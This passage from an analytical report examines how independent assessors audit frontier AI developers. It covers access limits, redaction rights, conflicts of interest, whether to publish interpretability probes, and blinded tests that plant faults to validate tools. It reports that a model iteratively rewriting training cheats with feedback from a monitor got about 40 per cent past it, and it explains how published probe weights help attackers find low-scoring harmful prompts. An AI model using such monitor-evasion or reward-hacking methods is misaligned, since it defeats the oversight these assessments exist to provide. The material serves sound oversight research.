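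Apollo has to judge whether a model's subversive reasoning would be detectable. Of its four claims, this one most needs internal readings, but Goodfire is the assessor that has them. OpenAI could improve both assessments by letting Apollo use Goodfire's readings and test how reliable they are.

### How far OpenAI fell short of Altman's promise

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' scopes are very narrow. She says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

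OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

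Ahmad has a point about narrow claims. An assessor who wants to know whether a training run rewarded cheating needs the checkpoints and the training data far more than the company's chat channels. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had none to follow either. Access to Slack could matter a good deal for work on internals, because the published record of a probe usually leaves out the versions that failed, and the people who built them will have discussed why.

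Mowshowitz thinks that the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, an agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but not Altman's promise. That seems right. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners without being forced to. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, which should show whether the limits were temporary.

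### Redactions and the right to describe them

Two METR reports, published three weeks after Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, give some idea of what redaction can involve. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help competitors develop AI faster.

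It is hard to call those redactions narrow when they cover most of the best evidence, though they may all have been justified. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the loss worse, because readers can more easily take an assessor's word for a clear fact than for a judgement call.

METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

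Apollo Research calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of one's own work "meta-transparency", and treats it as essential to its pilot. Its principles for embedded evaluations begin with testing what a developer claims, and its agreement with OpenAI adds rules for what happens to the results:

- Apollo will publish two reports, with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess.
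- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

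The rule about conversations has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But it also means Apollo can't publish an employee's warning unless OpenAI confirms it or a document supports it. Otherwise, readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

Every agreement ought to give assessors the right to describe the limits on their access to a model's internals. An assessor who can report "we had activations from one layer of one checkpoint, and the company refused our request to steer" tells readers fairly precisely which claims the results can't support. This disclosure reveals no trade secrets, and it makes a refusal slightly embarrassing for the company. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

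Transluce accepted a more damaging restriction, a ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce had studied that model under the present terms, it could not have published its findings, though they could have gone to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

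### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues organise the choices behind such agreements into seven questions. They give several options for each and recommend the following.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of the company's internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their lives |
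| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do assessments take place? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules agreed in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection |
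| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every three months, with a narrow right to redact |
| Who deals with serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government body if the others fail to act |

Under these recommendations, an assessor who studies alignment could expect white-box access to intermediate checkpoints, which the paper lists as one form of access a company might provide. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the recommended length of stay, and Apollo's two reports in four months come fairly close to the recommended publication rate.

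The argument for a continuous presence is especially strong for internal readings, because a probe can stop working after a model update. An assessor who validates a monitor in January and then leaves can't vouch for it in June. Assessors who stay can also follow a fix until it is complete. But people who share an office for years become friendly, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the assessors' coworkers who don't work at the company should periodically review the findings.

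Assessors need a promise that the company won't sue them for testing within the agreed scope. Companies worry that a court might order the assessor to hand over its files, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. A file of "deception" readings from a model's internals could look terrible in court, however often those readings are wrong, so companies have another reason to insist on careful wording.

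The paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the published reports would then have little value, since the worst ones would be missing. If a company insists on an exit clause, the assessor should at least be free to disclose when the company uses it.

### Goodfire's conflicts of interest

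Goodfire may be the best qualified of the four to read a model's internals, but its independence is the most doubtful. It sells interpretability tools, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in it in 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more on its own. OpenAI also says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which they will use to improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

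Goodfire may want to sell itself or its products to OpenAI, which gives it a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. It also has a reason to announce that its tools found something important, because each success advertises them. It could therefore be too gentle about OpenAI's conduct and too ready to treat its own false positives as real findings. Anthropic's stake is probably a smaller problem for readers than for OpenAI, which has to trust that nothing about its training methods will reach a competitor.

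Anthropic's criteria for evaluators would not cover all of this. They bar an evaluator from holding equity in the company it evaluates or depending on it financially or operationally. Goodfire could meet both conditions when evaluating OpenAI and still have turned down a multibillion-dollar offer from it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose minimum conditions Charnock and colleagues endorse, asks evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result.

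Disclosing the takeover interest would help readers discount a flattering report, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to write one. Cooling-off periods are aimed at people who change jobs. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, can't take paid work for a year from a bank they have supervised. OpenAI's protocols include both conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. But a takeover would move Goodfire's whole staff to OpenAI at once, so a useful rule would also cover the firm. It could forbid purchase talks during the assessment and for a year afterwards.

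These concerns are no reason for OpenAI to stop working with Goodfire. A debugging team that finds a fault in a training run has made the model safer, whoever it works for. But it would be a mistake to count Goodfire's work as independent assurance. If OpenAI wants to cite Goodfire's readings in a safety case, someone with no stake in Goodfire's tools should first measure their error rates.

METR has no tools to sell to its hosts, but its independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

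Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. That is some evidence of METR's independence, although the disagreement was over an early warning threshold and did Anthropic little harm. The objection about authority is harder to answer because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its examiners to leave. Only a law can change that, and the European Commission's powers are strong because a company can't withdraw them.

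### Publishing the tool, its results or neither

An assessor with a good probe has to decide how much of it to publish. Publishing lets other researchers find mistakes, and several results that auditors now rely on gained or lost credibility only when someone else tried to repeat them. But publishing may also help people evade the tool and may expose trade secrets or users' conversations.

Charnock and colleagues describe Anthropic's test of how easily a monitor that reads text can be evaded. The monitor reliably detected about 90 per cent of the known ways of cheating in training that Anthropic tried on it. Anthropic then had a model rewrite the detected cheats repeatedly, showing it the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40 per cent of them fell below the monitor's threshold for a severe case. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, and a probe's output reveals much less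 than written reasoning does, but the result suggests that feedback from a monitor helps anyone trying to evade it.

A published probe is more useful to an attacker if the model's weights are also public, because the attacker can then compute the probe's score for any prompt and search for harmful prompts that score low. For a closed model, the probe's weights are nearly useless to attackers and honest researchers alike, because neither has the activations to multiply them by. Researchers outside the company can still replicate the work by trying the method on an open model. An attacker can do that too, and some attacks found this way will also work on the closed model.

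The length of a probe's list of weights also reveals the width of the model's activations, a design detail that many developers keep secret. The training examples are more sensitive. If they come from real conversations, publishing them could expose users. A list of the attacks the builders thought of also shows an attacker which ones they missed. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since the evidence for each label is a set of passages that may include private messages.

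The table compares three ways of dealing with this for a closed model.

| | Full publication | Disclosure to a regulator only | Validation results without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check the work? | They can criticise the method and repeat it on open models | No | They can compare error rates but not find out why a tool fails |
| Help to people who want to evade it | Most | Least, unless the regulator has a leak | Little, if the report leaves out examples and thresholds |
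| Risk to trade secrets and users | High | Low | Low |
| Whom readers have to trust | The company, to be using the tool it published | The regulator, to understand the tool | Whoever built the test |

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the best case for publishing more. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too new for anyone to settle questions by private judgement. Published evidence lets companies copy each other's safety methods, which they can seldom discuss in private for social and legal reasons. It brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development. It also lets outsiders judge the assessors, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

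Cotra accepts that disclosure has limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. For METR's risk report on four companies in early 2026, each company received a private report and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. If a regulator relied only on such private reports, it would have the evidence, but few people could dispute how it interpreted them.

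For most internal tools, the best compromise is probably to combine the options. The assessor publishes the method and error rates, and gives the regulator everything. The company also publishes a fingerprint of the exact tool, threshold and test set. This short code changes if anyone alters the files, so a regulator can confirm a year later that nobody swapped the tool after the test. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the files' contents, provided the company adds a long random number to them first. Once the company retires a model, it could also release the old probe, after removing users' data.

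*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's principles is to give companies time to fix a finding before an assessor publishes it. A delay is sensible for a flaw like the one METR found in March, which would have let anyone who knew the setting switch off the monitoring. Software security researchers commonly allow 90 days, but a hidden aim may take much longer to fix, if anyone knows how, and meanwhile people are using the model. The agreement should therefore set a maximum delay and let the assessor announce at once that a serious finding exists.

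### Validating tools that only the developer can run

The developer has the model's activations, the staff and the computing power, so it will usually build the interpretability tools that run every day. This needn't be a problem if someone else validates them. An untested tool from an independent laboratory deserves less trust than a developer's tool with a measured detection rate.

The validation itself is difficult to arrange on a closed model. To measure how many faults a tool finds, an assessor has to plant faults in copies of the company's own model, and the company has to do the training. It would then know the answers. One way round this is to divide the work:

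1. The assessor writes a collection of training sets. Some of them plant a fault and others are harmless decoys.
2. One team at the company trains a copy of the model on each set and labels the copies with code numbers.
3. Another team, which has not seen the training sets, runs the tool on every copy and submits its findings.
4. The assessor scores the findings and publishes the detection rate and the false positive rate.

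The two teams could still talk to each other, and an assessor on site would make that riskier for them.

A company should get only a few attempts at such a test. Suppose it has 20 versions of a tool, each of which detects 60 per cent of faults on average, and the test contains 100 faults. Luck typically moves each score by about 5 percentage points, so if the company submits all 20 versions and reports only the best score, it can expect to report about 69 per cent. Publishing the number of attempts beside the result would remove most of the temptation to do this.

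### The shortage of assessors

All of these safeguards need people, and few organisations can do the work. METR appears in two of the five agreements, at rival companies. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six, and using AI models to help analyse the transcripts cost about $400,000. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

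The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues point out that the pool is too small to exclude everyone with past connections to a frontier developer. Rotation and cooling-off periods shrink it further. If ten developers each hosted six assessors, and every assessor had to take a year away after two years inside, the field would need 90 people instead of 60. Cooling-off rules also make the job less attractive to people whom AI companies would hire. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which protects its independence but means someone else has to pay the salaries.

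Small organisations that hold several companies' secrets are also attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and run up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, and has since spent more on security. Auditors reduce this risk when they work on the developer's premises and equipment, because the most sensitive material never has to leave.

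Funding would help, provided it doesn't come directly from the company being assessed. Bank supervision offers a model too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at America's largest banks and charges the banks fees, but a bank can't choose its examiners or cut their pay. AI developers could similarly pay fees into a fund, and a public body could assign the assessors.

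Training more people for interpretability work may be easier than training them for other parts of an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues have released models with hidden aims, along with their training data, so newcomers can practise on the kind of problem that Anthropic set its own researchers. A regulator could use similar models with new, secret faults as an entrance exam.
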